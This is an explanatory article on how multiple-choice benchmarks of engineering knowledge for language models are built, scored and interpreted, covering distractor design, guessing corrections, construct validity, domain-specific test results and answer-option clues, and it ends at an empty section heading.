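# Multiple-choice benchmarks of engineering knowledge in language models: what they measure and where they stop short of real work

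## What a multiple-choice benchmark is and how one is made from a textbook

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, that researchers use to measure what a language model knows about a subject. A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue or answer text. Each question has exactly one right answer, called the key, and the wrong options are called distractors. Engineering questions come mostly from textbooks, university courses, professional exams and technical standards. The model's score is the percentage of questions on which it picks the key.

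The format's main attraction is that a computer can mark the answers. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, chose it because free text was "notoriously difficult to evaluate". They showed GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, up to five solved examples and then a new question, ending the text at the word "Answer:". Their program compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the letters A to D as the next piece of text, and took the most probable letter as the model's choice. Newer models reason at length before they answer, so the marking program has to find the chosen letter in a long response. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, search the output for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, then try a second pattern. If both searches fail, the program picks an option at random. A model that never named an answer would therefore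 still get chance accuracy, the score from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten.

### The general tests that field tests imitate

Most engineering question sets copy the design of a few general ones. MMLU, built by Hendrycks and colleagues, has four options per question and covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while people without special training, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human test-takers where such data existed and an educated guess elsewhere.

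By mid-2024 the leading models scored 86% to 87% on MMLU, so the benchmark hardly distinguished them. This is called saturation. Wang and colleagues responded with MMLU-Pro, which drops the easy questions, adds harder ones that take several steps of reasoning, and raises the number of options to ten.

GPQA, short for "Google-proof Q&A", is designed to be hard in another way. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes it as 448 questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, on which skilled and motivated non-experts scored 34%. Evaluators mostly use its hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond. *SuperGPQA* (2025), from the research group M-A-P and ByteDance, is broader, covering 285 graduate subjects, many of which were missing from earlier tests.

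The top score for MMLU comes from the tracking site CodeSOTA, and the one for MMLU-Pro comes from Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* page. The GPQA score is the research group Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, and the SuperGPQA score dates from that test's launch. Stronger models have since come out, so the scores in the last column are best read as lower bounds.

| Test | Released | Questions | Options | Engineering share | Leading score |
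|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | about 14,000 | 4 | 1% | 92.4% (GPT-5.2) |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 12,032 | up to 10 | 8% | 89.8% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 448 | 4 | none | 87% on Diamond (Grok 4) |
| SuperGPQA | February 2025 | 26,529 | 4 to 10 | 30% | 61.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |

MMLU has 145 engineering questions, all on electrical engineering, so a model could miss every one and lose only about one point overall. GPQA also has almost no engineering questions, so a high score on either benchmark is little evidence of engineering knowledge. MMLU-Pro has 969, but 902 of them come from one website of worked problems. Only SuperGPQA covers the field broadly. Its 7,892 engineering questions range from bridges and power systems to metallurgy and wood science, and 55% of them require calculation.

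### From a chapter to a question set

Making a benchmark starts with choosing the source material. The *SuperGPQA* team let only experts (people who had a doctorate or were working toward one) choose sources, and it preferred textbook examples with worked solutions. The team adopted these rules after annotators had relied on exercise websites, whose answers were often wrong and took considerable time and money to correct. Several leading models made the same mistakes as the websites, in the same steps, which suggests that they had been trained on those pages.

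This first stage also removes most circuit diagrams, dimensioned drawings and design charts, which matters a great deal for engineering. *SuperGPQA* excludes any material that depends on an image, and Wang and colleagues threw out questions that need a figure or a table.

A language model can also do much of this work. *Pro-QuEST* (Gollapalli, Hakam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns training books for the networking company Cisco into quizzes. A model finds the table of contents, splits the book into sections, extracts each section's key terms, and uses the text and terms to write questions, answer options and answer keys. The generated questions were easier than those on Cisco's own certification exams. The small models in the trial each answered 32% to 43% of the generated questions correctly, against 11% to 16% of the exam questions. For the advanced certification, GPT-4o's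 questions also focused more on definitions, while the real exam focused more on the features of particular products. Textbook chapters contain many definitions, and a model without further guidance seems to turn them into questions.

Now take a worked example of the kind that a chapter on low-voltage distribution might contain. A three-phase supply carries power on three live conductors whose voltages peak in turn. A 400 V three-phase cable carries 100 A over 80 m to a load with a power factor of 0.9. The power factor is cos φ, where φ is the angle by which current and voltage are out of step. The cable has a resistance R of 0.40 ohm/km and a reactance X, its opposition to changes in current, of 0.08 ohm/km. How much voltage is lost along the way? The textbook formula is

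ΔV = √3 · I · L · (R cos φ + X sin φ)

With cos φ = 0.9, sin φ is 0.436, so the bracket comes to 0.360 + 0.035 = 0.395 ohm/km. Multiplying by 100 A and 0.08 km gives 3.16 V, and multiplying that by √3 gives 5.5 V, or 1.4% of 400 V, which is the key.

Good distractors come from mistakes that people really make. Leaving out √3 gives 3.2 V, and applying it twice gives 9.5 V. Doubling the length gives 10.9 V, which would be the right method in a single-phase circuit, where the current goes out and comes back through the same cable, but is wrong here. A wrong choice then indicates which step failed. *SuperGPQA* likewise instructs its annotators to use common slips, such as sign and rounding errors, when they convert a calculation into a multiple-choice question.

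It is easy to fill four options this way but hard to fill ten. For the cable question, one could add 5.0 V (reactance forgotten), 6.3 V (the single-phase formula) and 3.4 V (sine and cosine swapped), but more honest mistakes soon become hard to find. Test makers then use a language model to write more options. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write six extra distractors per question, and *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) adds plausible options to MMLU-Pro questions in repeated rounds to make them even harder. In *SuperGPQA*, a randomly chosen model writes a distractor with a subtle mathematical error, and an annotator checks it.

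A question can be easier to answer than its number of options suggests. One *SuperGPQA* question, labeled hard, gives a 10 W transmitter and asks for the received power and path loss at 10 km. Each of the ten options shows a formula and the two resulting numbers. Six of the formulas are visibly wrong, with 3π, 5π or 6π where the standard formula has 4π, or with the wrong exponent. Path loss is transmitted power divided by received power, so the two numbers in a correct option must multiply to 10 W, and they do in only one of the remaining four. A solver who remembers the form of the formula can therefore find the correct answer without calculating the wavelength.

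An optics question in MMLU-Pro has the opposite problem. The solver must find the focal length in water of a lens whose focal length in air is 10 inches. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, subtracted two refractive indices where it should have divided them, and got 26.5 inches. None of the distractors matched the result of this mistake, so the list of ten options revealed that there was an error. GPT-4o's response noted the mismatch but chose the nearest option, 25.2 inches, instead of the correct answer, 35.2 inches.

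A reviewer then checks the question for defects, and the cable question has three. First, it doesn't specify the line-to-line drop, so a competent engineer could defend the "wrong" option of 3.2 V, which is the drop between one conductor and neutral. Second, it doesn't state that the current lags the voltage, and a leading current gives 4.5 V. The third defect is harder to spot. Someone who ignores both the power factor and the reactance, and just multiplies √3 by current and resistance, gets 5.54 V, which rounds to the keyed answer. With these numbers, a solver who has never heard of power factor can therefore get the question right. At a power factor of 0.7, the correct method would give 4.7 V and the shortcut 5.5 V.

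Large projects look for such defects partly by machine. Wang and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, check all the options for distractors that might be correct. Human experts then reviewed the ones it flagged and removed more than 2,200. *SuperGPQA* tested its questions on seven models and treated it as a warning sign when several chose the same wrong option. Experts then spent over half an hour on each suspect question. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a very hard test of 2,500 questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice, required a written solution with each submission and two rounds of expert review.

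Many projects also filter out easy questions, which changes what a score means. Wang and colleagues discarded every MMLU question that more than four of eight small models answered correctly. This removed 42% of the total, including 55 of the 145 engineering questions. Phan and colleagues accepted only questions that leading models had failed. A score of 60% on a filtered set means that a model correctly answered 60% of the harder questions that remained, not that it has mastered 60% of the textbook.

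The last step is to split the questions into sets. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five questions per subject as worked examples and 1,540 for tuning, and kept 14,079 for the test. All of these are public, so anyone can repeat the measurement, but the questions can also end up in the training data of later models (contamination). Phan and colleagues therefore keep a private set alongside the public one. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably adapted to the test. Companies sometimes already have a private set. Cisco's exam banks, for example, are proprietary, so models are unlikely to have trained on them.

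### Reading a score

Suppose a finished set has 500 four-option questions and a model gets 85% of them right. Some of those hits are luck. If the model truly knows a share c of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy a with k options will be c + (1 − c)/k. Solving for c gives the correction for guessing:

c = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here that is (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75, or 80%. With ten options the same 85% would correct to 83%.

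The formula assumes that a solver who doesn't know the answer guesses blindly. A solver who can rule out two of the four options has an even chance of guessing correctly, so the correction subtracts too little. Some models even beat chance when they see only the options, without the question. The corrected score is useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, but it doesn't measure what a model knows.

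A score also depends on which questions happened to be included. The standard error of a score a on n questions is √(a(1 − a)/n). For 85% on 500 questions it is 1.6 points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, roughly 3 points either way. The corrected score has a wider margin, about 4 points, because the correction stretches the scale. Epoch AI's list gives DeepSeek-R1 71.7% on GPQA Diamond with an error of 3.2 points, which matches the formula for 198 questions. On MMLU's 145 engineering questions, a score of 85% would have a margin of nearly 6 points, so a gap of three or four points between two models there is only weak evidence that one is better.

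Even this margin is too narrow for a textbook set, because the formula treats each question as an independent draw. A chapter may supply a dozen questions that all depend on one equation, and a model that gets the equation wrong will miss all of them. The margin also covers only sampling error, not wrong answer keys or distractors that give away the answer.

### What engineering design adds, and construct validity

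In practice, the cable problem starts with a client who wants power at a pump house 80 m away. The engineer must find out, or make a defensible assumption about, whether 100 A is only the running current, with several times that drawn on starting, and whether a second pump will be added within five years. The engineer must also choose the cable, which the textbook question had specified. A thicker cable loses less voltage but costs more and may not fit the existing duct. Calculating the voltage drop with the textbook formula takes a few minutes, but whether 1.4% is acceptable depends on the country's wiring rules and how much voltage the rest of the installation has already used up. The choice must then appear consistently in a calculation sheet, a drawing and a cable schedule that a contractor can build from. Finally, a qualified person signs off the work and is responsible if the cable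 overheats.

Psychologists who design tests use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, the "construct". A test can fall short by leaving out part of the ability, as a written driving exam leaves out steering, or by rewarding something else, such as a knack for spotting odd options. The cable question has both faults, because it omits the choice of cable and a solver who ignores power factor can still get full marks.

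Test makers acknowledge some of these limits. Wang and colleagues say that multiple choice may miss depth of comprehension that open-ended answers would reveal. Phan and colleagues write that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would demonstrate expert performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest a capacity for autonomous research. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks and concluded that fixed tests cannot easily simulate changing real-world conditions. Misinterpretation tends to come later, when someone takes "85% on engineering questions" to mean "85% as good as an engineer".

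Whether a multiple-choice score is valid therefore depends on what it is meant to measure. A well-reviewed set like the one above is a reasonable way to measure command of textbook engineering, meaning the facts, the formulas and their routine application, and a careful maker can reduce its faults. The score is at best indirect evidence of the ability to do engineering work. The strength of that evidence depends on whether models that score well on the questions also do well when the options are removed, when the numbers change, and when the task is to produce a design that works.

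## Scores on multiple-choice tests in engineering subjects

Because the general benchmarks contain so little engineering, universities, companies and trade bodies have written question sets for their own fields. Some draw on a course or a textbook, others on technical standards or tables of machine faults. Almost all the models they tested are now out of date. By December 2026 OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic to Claude Fable 5.2 and Google to Gemini 4, and none of the studies below includes them. The scores are therefore better evidence of what each test can detect than of how good models are today.

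### Questions from courses and textbooks

Systems engineering is the discipline of planning a complex system, such as a ship's communications, so that its parts work together throughout its life. In *Introducing SysEngBench*, Bell and Longshore (2024) built a set of 116 questions from the lecture slides of an introductory course at the Naval Postgraduate School. They wrote the questions with some help from AI, and a systems engineer checked each one. In April 2024 they reported scores for three small open models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). A Mistral model got 89%, Orca 2 got 79% and Llama 2 got 78%. Bell and Longshore say students a year into the program should know the answers, but no students took the test.

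A score of 89% from such a small model leaves stronger ones little room to do better. Bell and Longshore acknowledge that the questions are simple and deal mostly with high-level concepts. The Mistral and Orca models did worst on functional analysis, which breaks a system into the tasks it must perform. But that topic had only 11 questions, so each one is worth 9 percentage points.

The most useful comparison with people is Arranz (2026), *Human-Referenced Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which tested eight chatbots in 2025 on 100 questions from an introductory mining course at the University of the Philippines. Instructors had used the questions in quizzes and exams but never put them online, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each chatbot answered the questions three times, and Arranz compared the results with those of 100 students. GPT-5 averaged 79.0%, Gemini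 2.5 78.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.3%. The students averaged 68.5%, with scores from 29% to 95%, which puts GPT-5 at the 84th percentile. Gemini 1.0, from December 2023, averaged 50.7%.

With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the top three models, but it does show a real improvement from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 2.5. The models were asked for only the answer letters, so those that do better when they write out their working may have scored below their best.

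*TMIQ* (Olowe and Chitnis, 2025), a test of electronics and measurement, is much harder to guess because each question has about 20 wrong answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the 3,000 questions and their wrong answers from 19 sources, mostly textbooks. The subjects range from radio and chip design to analog circuits, a field with several tests of its own. The model being tested ranks the options and scores when it puts the correct answer first, so chance accuracy is about 5%. In September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 33.5%, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash with 27.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro with 24.9% and GPT-4o with 22.3%.

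Some of this difficulty comes from how the test was written and graded rather than from the electronics. Olowe and Chitnis tolerated some poor answer keys, reasoning that a ranking would still be informative. They also found that models generally scored higher on questions written by a model from their own family. This may be why Gemini 1.5 Flash beat GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o led it 55% to 44% on the engineering questions of MMLU-Pro. When they told Gemini 1.5 Pro to reason step by step, its score fell to 1.4% because the grading program could read only 166 of its 3,000 answers. About a quarter of those 166 were right, the same share as without the reasoning.

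In results from March 2026 on Cisco's quiz generator, Pro-QuEST, Gollapalli and colleagues compared three smaller models from Alibaba and Meta with three larger ones: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The larger models did clearly better on every type of question. The smaller ones did worst on questions about quantities and questions that required interpretation, though they also lost marks by adding explanations that the grading program couldn't parse. All three large models failed on 9% to 19% of Cisco's real exam questions, compared with 1% to 12% of the generated ones. The only people to try the generated quizzes were 16 visitors to a Cisco event, and their points depended partly on speed, so their scores can't be compared with the models'.

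Instructors at Miami University in Ohio had a model take whole courses, using a procedure described in *LLM Prompting Methodology and Taxonomy to Benchmark our Engineering Curriculums* (Jamieson, Bhunia and colleagues, 2025). The instructor puts each quiz, exam or assignment into a standard prompt, grades the answer like a student's, and gives zero for anything the model can't attempt. Because this isn't a multiple-choice test, it is a good check on what such tests leave out.

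Jamieson, Ricco and colleagues (2025), in *Results and Evaluation of an Early LLM Benchmarking*, applied the procedure to four courses, using Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, both from 2024. In Circuits I, Claude averaged 62% on the quizzes and exams, often because it overlooked components in the circuit diagrams. Labs make up 30% of the grade, and Claude can't operate an oscilloscope, so it failed the course with 43.6%. A student who copied Claude's answers and earned the usual 90% in the lab would have passed with 70.6%. In digital design, Claude earned 71.5 of 102 points. In signals and systems, GPT-4o earned 82.7%, partly because homework received full marks for completion. In energy systems, Claude scored higher than the students on homework (97.7% vs. 90.4%) but much lower on written reflections (21.2% vs. 91.8%). The instructors knew they were grading a model, which may have influenced them.

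### Questions from standards and plant knowledge

A textbook mostly explains principles, from which a good student can work out a forgotten result. A standard also sets details that could have been different, such as the length of a timer, so that equipment from different manufacturers works together. A reader can't derive these details and has to remember them or look them up.

*TeleQnA* (Maatouk, Ayed and colleagues, 2023) tests both kinds of knowledge in telecommunications. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from about 25,000 pages of standards, research articles and overviews. A second copy of GPT-3.5 then answered each question using the source text, and questions were discarded if its answer differed from the answer key. This removes many questions with faulty keys, but probably also some sound questions about difficult passages. Telecom experts reviewed the rest, leaving 10,000 questions.

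In 2023 GPT-4 answered about 87% of the vocabulary questions correctly but did much worse on the details of standards. GPT-3.5 scored about 67% on a sample of 1,000 questions and was roughly 7 points behind GPT-4 in every category. Working telecom professionals did about as well as the models. When Maatouk and colleagues added relevant passages to the prompt, scores rose considerably, especially where the models had been weak. A low score on standards may therefore matter little if the model can consult the documents when it is used.

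*FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge that maintenance engineers need about which sensor gives early warning of which fault. Its questions come from tables in standards published by ISO, the international standards body. Each row is a fault, each column is something a sensor can measure, and a tick means that the measurement helps to detect the fault. For a turbine, for example, a tick links power output to an unbalanced rotor. A program turned the ticks and blanks into questions about the most relevant or the irrelevant sensor or fault, using expert-written templates and no language model. The benchmark has 8,296 questions on ten kinds of machine, 2,667 of them with a single right answer.

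Those 2,667 questions have two to five options each, so random guessing would get about 28% right. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score in mid-2025, at 60.4%. When Constantinides and colleagues reworded the questions and relabeled the options, its score fell to 44.2%, largely because it more often chose a wrong option in addition to the right one.

Four reliability engineers and a data scientist were also given 80 of the questions. The three engineers who took both halves averaged 60.2%, which seems to match o1's score, but two differences weaken the comparison. The engineers could answer "don't know", and their percentages leave those questions out. If these count as misses, their average drops to about 56%. The model's score also comes from the full set of 2,667 questions rather than the 80.

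Some of the engineers' wrong answers may also be reasonable disagreements with the table. The three engineers agreed with one another only moderately, and a blank cell counts as "irrelevant" even if an experienced person has seen that sensor pick up the fault. The data scientist, who had no such experience, scored 21% on one half and 43% on the other, so the questions do measure something that people learn on the job.

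Constantinides and colleagues then extended every question to ten options, and o1's score fell to 5.7%, below the 10% expected from blind guessing. They take the drop as a sign that models are easily distracted. However, the prompt didn't say that only one option was correct, and o1 chose 3.7 on average, which counted as a miss even when they included the answer marked correct. Its choices included that answer 41% of the time, slightly more than the 37% expected from choosing that many at random. Five OpenAI models of very different strength all scored between 5.5% and 5.7%. This suggests a fault in the extended questions or their answer keys, and I would give the result little weight as evidence of what models know about sensors.

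### Weak subfields, recall and reasoning

A large question set can show where in a field a model is weak. On FailureSensorIQ, o1 correctly answered 44% of the questions on electric motors and 71% of those on electric generators. Each group has 234 questions, so the margin of error is about 6 points, too small to explain the 27-point gap. Models tended to score higher on machines with more published research, though the correlation was mild. In TMIQ, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the right answer first for 42% of the questions from a book on radio circuit design, but for only 22% of those from a book on instrumentation and measurement. Given such results, a company that wants a model for motor maintenance or test equipment could at least test those areas further.

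Whether models are better at recalling facts than at reasoning with them is harder to settle. The most detailed evidence concerns computer architecture, the design of processors and memory. Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *QuArch*, released a first set of 1,500 questions in January 2025, on which the best closed model scored 84% and the best small open model 72%. Their enlarged set, *QuArch* v1.0, has 2,671 questions, including many from university exams, and sorts them by the main skill they require. These are the scores of five of the models in the 2026 conference version:

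| Model | Recall | Analysis | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4% | 73.0% | 79.4% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (text questions only) | 84.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.2% | 34.6% | 26.2% | 28.0% |

GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick differ by 3 points on recall but by 38 points on analysis, so judging them by recall alone would make them seem nearly equal.

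The table doesn't separate skill from question format, however. The set has 1,547 multiple-choice questions and 1,124 free-form questions. Judging by the counts, nearly all the recall questions are multiple-choice and nearly all the others are free-form, so some of the gap may come from the format. Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-5.2's recall score from 88.4% to 84.5%, which removes about a quarter of the 15-point gap between its recall score and its overall score on the other skills. For Llama 4 Maverick, the same correction removes only a tenth of a gap of more than 50 points. Guessing therefore explains a small part of the gap, but clues in the answer options could explain more. Separating format from skill requires asking the same questions both ways, as EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, has done in its field.

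Arranz kept the format constant and found no clear difference between chatbots' scores on questions that required calculation or analysis and their scores on questions about facts and concepts. Only one of the eight chatbots, GPT-4, showed a statistically significant difference, and with eight separate tests there is a one-in-three chance of at least one such result by luck. But 100 questions are too few to rule out a difference. If half were of each kind, GPT-5 could be 15 points worse on one kind without the test detecting it.

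GPT-4o made an error in the Miami courses that a question testing only recall would not have revealed. The error involved the z-transform, a standard way of rewriting a sampled signal so that it is easier to analyze. For the signal aᵏ, which is multiplied by a at every step, the transform is z/(z − a). GPT-4o gave this formula correctly when Jamieson and colleagues asked for it directly, but it repeatedly used 1/(z − a) in longer exam problems.

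### The case for multiple choice

The strongest argument for these tests is that they are cheaper and more precise than the alternatives. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered all 3,000 TMIQ questions in 32 minutes for 9 cents, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only $40. People can dispute the answer key, but no one has to judge whether the model's choice matches it. For the free-form questions in *QuArch*, by contrast, Prakash and colleagues recruited 11 experts to grade 925 responses as a check on their automatic grader, and the first two experts disagreed about 84 of them.

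Large numbers of questions also make the result more precise. A score of 75% on 10,000 questions has a margin of error of less than 1 point, while a score of 70% on 20 design tasks has a margin of about 20 points. Several chip-design benchmarks have only 10 or 20 tasks, too few to reliably distinguish a model that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds three-quarters of the time. A single design task also draws on only a few pages of a field's knowledge, while TeleQnA samples 25,000 pages.

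Some evidence also suggests that the knowledge in question sets helps with design. Prakash and colleagues trained two open models on answers and explanations for 45 *QuArch* questions about memory and matrix multiplication. They then had each model design a chip's memory, using a simulator to check whether the design met limits on area and energy. Google's Gemma 3 succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, up from 6 before the training, and Llama 3.3 in 19 of 20, up from 11. All 45 questions were free-form and close to the subject of the task, so the result supports the value of the knowledge more than the value of a multiple-choice score.

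For a company with a dozen candidate models, this makes a question set a good first screen. In an afternoon it can show which models lack basic knowledge of the field. It separates small models from large ones fairly well but separates the leading models poorly, as the recall scores in *QuArch* show. A low score shouldn't always rule a model out. If the job allows the model to consult manuals, the company should rerun the test with the relevant pages in the prompt. Search tools alone may not help. On FailureSensorIQ, Llama 4 Maverick dropped from 56% to 48% when it could search Wikipedia and a repository of research papers.

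### From a score to a job

None of these studies observed a model doing an engineer's job, so they can't show how well a score predicts performance at work. A few included tasks somewhat closer to that job, and models often ranked differently on them than on the multiple-choice questions. Olowe and Chitnis wrote 101 tasks in which the model had to produce the exact command that makes a particular oscilloscope perform an operation. GPT-4o did best on these tasks, although it had come fourth on the multiple-choice questions. Models also did much better when the prompt included the instrument's programming manual, which an engineer would normally use.

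In telecommunications, the GSMA, the trade body of mobile network operators, runs a leaderboard that combines TeleQnA with other tests. In the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*, two small models released in 2025 and tested in January 2026 have nearly the same TeleQnA score, 78.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 78.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When they had to identify which committee was responsible for an excerpt from the mobile standards, Claude got 51% and gpt-oss-20b got 25%. Both got about 32% on telecom mathematics, and on problems based on network logs Claude got 27% and gpt-oss-20b got 38%. Each of these other tests has only 100 questions, so the difference on logs could be luck, but the difference on standards is too large for that. Two models with nearly the same multiple-choice score can therefore differ a great deal on other work in the same field.

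The GSMA drew a similar conclusion from a later round of tests, which showed a gap between fluency in telecom language and the structured reasoning needed to configure a network. *TelecomGPT* (2024) had already argued that even extremely high multiple-choice accuracy might not be enough for practical use. Training can narrow the gap. In June 2026 TelecomGPT-R1, a model from Khalifa University, averaged 89.6% on the GSMA leaderboard, according to Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard* (2026), though that figure is an average over tests rather than a record of running a network.

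Constantinides and colleagues came closest to real plant data. They asked a language model to name the five most useful sensors for each of six prediction problems, such as the failure of a compressor's radiator, and compared its choices with recorded measurements. In three cases, the five included the sensor most strongly correlated with the outcome. For the compressor's bearings, the best of the five had a correlation of only 0.05, while the most informative sensor, which the model left out, reached 0.36.

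Engineers also take multiple-choice exams, and people who defend multiple-choice scores sometimes cite this. In most US states, an engineer who wants a license must pass two exams that consist largely of multiple-choice questions, the Fundamentals of Engineering exam and a later one in a specialty. But the candidate normally also needs an accredited degree, with its laboratory work and design projects, and about four years of experience under qualified engineers. Licensing boards use the exams to check that someone with this background has a sufficiently broad command of the subject, not as a substitute for the background.

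The same score supports different conclusions about a person and a model. A graduate who can answer questions about circuits has usually built and measured some, so the exam result is a sign of abilities that the exam doesn't test. A language model can pass the exam without having those abilities. Claude 3.5, for example, passed most of its Circuits I quizzes and exams but couldn't do the labs. A company that wants to rely on a model therefore needs to try it under supervision first, for example by giving it past projects and having engineers check every result.

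## The same questions with and without answer options

The most direct way to find out how much answer options help a model is to remove them and ask the same question again. An engineer choosing a cable for a pump house has no list of four voltage drops to pick from. In the cable question worked through earlier, a solver who forgets the cable's reactance gets 5.0 V, and one who uses the single-phase formula gets 6.3 V. Both would be wrong without the options, but with them, each solver finds no exact match, picks the nearest option, 5.5 V, and earns full marks.

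### Choosing, checking and producing

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe the difference in terms of sets. Every question has a set of correct answers, often a large one. For the cable question, it includes "5.5 V", "0.0055 kV" and "about five and a half volts". To answer without options, a model has to find a member of that set among all the text it could write. A multiple-choice question gives it one member and a few incorrect answers, so it only has to tell them apart. It can do this using any feature that distinguishes the correct option, even one unrelated to engineering.

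Checking is another different task, in which the solver sees one proposed answer and decides whether it is correct. Someone who can do this reliably can also answer any multiple-choice question by checking each option. The reverse doesn't hold, because a person who can pick the best of four answers may still accept a wrong one shown on its own. Engineers spend much of their time producing calculations and checking other people's, but they rarely get a list that is guaranteed to contain the right answer. Such lists are also rare in ordinary chatbot use. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, cite a study of real conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice.

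When a question has many acceptable answers, producing one can be easier than deciding whether a borderline answer is good enough. This may be true of some design problems, but a textbook calculation usually has one right answer, and answer options make that kind of question easier.

### Clues in the options

A choices-only test measures how much the options reveal about the answer by having a model pick the right one without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to do this. They used a benchmark's own training questions where it had some and half of its test questions otherwise, then tested the model on questions not used in training. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance accuracy is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro and 34% on SuperGPQA, where chance is 10%.

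With the correction for guessing, these scores become 19%, 34% and 27%. MMLU-Pro's ten options therefore make blind guessing less successful than MMLU's four, but they reveal more about the correct answer, probably because a language model wrote the extra distractors. When the tool YourBench used a model to write both the questions and all the options for an imitation of MMLU, the choices-only score rose to 61%. A quiz generated from a company manual in the same way could have the same flaw.

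Some of the clues are easy to see. One biology question in MMLU-Pro asks what bacterial cells lack. The key lists six structures, while every other option lists three. Another question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine of the ten options give a number in J/K, and the key is "0" with no unit.

A model doesn't necessarily use such a clue. Without the options, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, calculated the entropy change of the nitrogen alone, about 2.9 J/K. The total change also includes the surroundings, which lose exactly as much entropy as the gas gains, so the total is zero. When Gemma saw the options, it made the same mistake and chose the nearest value, 3.2 J/K, instead of the odd-looking zero. Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone when it had no special training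 for the task. The 41% measures how much information the options contain, but a model that also sees the question may not use most of it.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested directly whether models answer from the options alone. They searched six sets of commonsense questions for pairs in which the right answer to each question was a plausible wrong answer to the other, then gave both questions the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain". A model that ignores the question can do no better than chance on such pairs.

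They built 820 questions this way and ran 12 open models on them. If some models had ranked higher on the original questions because of clues, they would have dropped on the new ones. The order hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many solved examples the prompt contained. This means that only about three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

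This is good evidence that no model relied on clues much more than the others did. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because clues could have added ten points to every model's score without changing the ranking. The models were also fairly small, dated from 2023 and 2024, and answered without reasoning first, and the questions required no calculation.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave newer models, which reason before they answer, the answer options without the questions. All 12 models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on a set of school science questions. In their written reasoning, models sometimes picked an option for a trivial reason, such as its being the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the missing question probably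 was. When a model tried to reconstruct a school science question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly.

Reconstructing a question from its answer options takes knowledge of the subject, so a high choices-only score doesn't prove that a test is worthless. However, the model's written reasoning may not be what led to its answer, and a model that had seen the published question in training could also "reconstruct" it. Even if the reasoning is genuine, it depends on a list of answers that an engineer at work wouldn't have.

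### When the model sees the options

Raman and colleagues measured how much answer options help models that also see the question. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. In one arrangement the model saw the question and options together, and in another it saw only the question. In a third it reasoned about the question first, then saw the options and had to name a letter immediately.

In the third arrangement, multiple choice remained a good guide to how well a model did without options. When large models could reason with the options in view, however, they did significantly better than they did in free-form answers. Raman and colleagues define the extra accuracy, which they call exploitation, as

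E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT · (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is the accuracy with k options and A_FT the accuracy without them. Suppose a model scores 85% with four options and 60% without. Then E is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, which means that 15 correct answers in every 100 depend on seeing the options. The raw gap of 25 points overstates the effect because it includes lucky guesses.

Adding "none of the above" as an option, and sometimes making it the right answer, reduced the advantage models get from seeing the options. Making the distractors harder didn't reliably reduce it, and for some models increased it. Hiding the options until the model has finished reasoning would be the neatest solution, but it only works for models that can be made to answer as soon as they see the options, and reasoning models start reasoning again. Since the leading models now all reason, the dependable way to measure what they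 can do without options is to leave the options out entirely.

### Grading free-form answers

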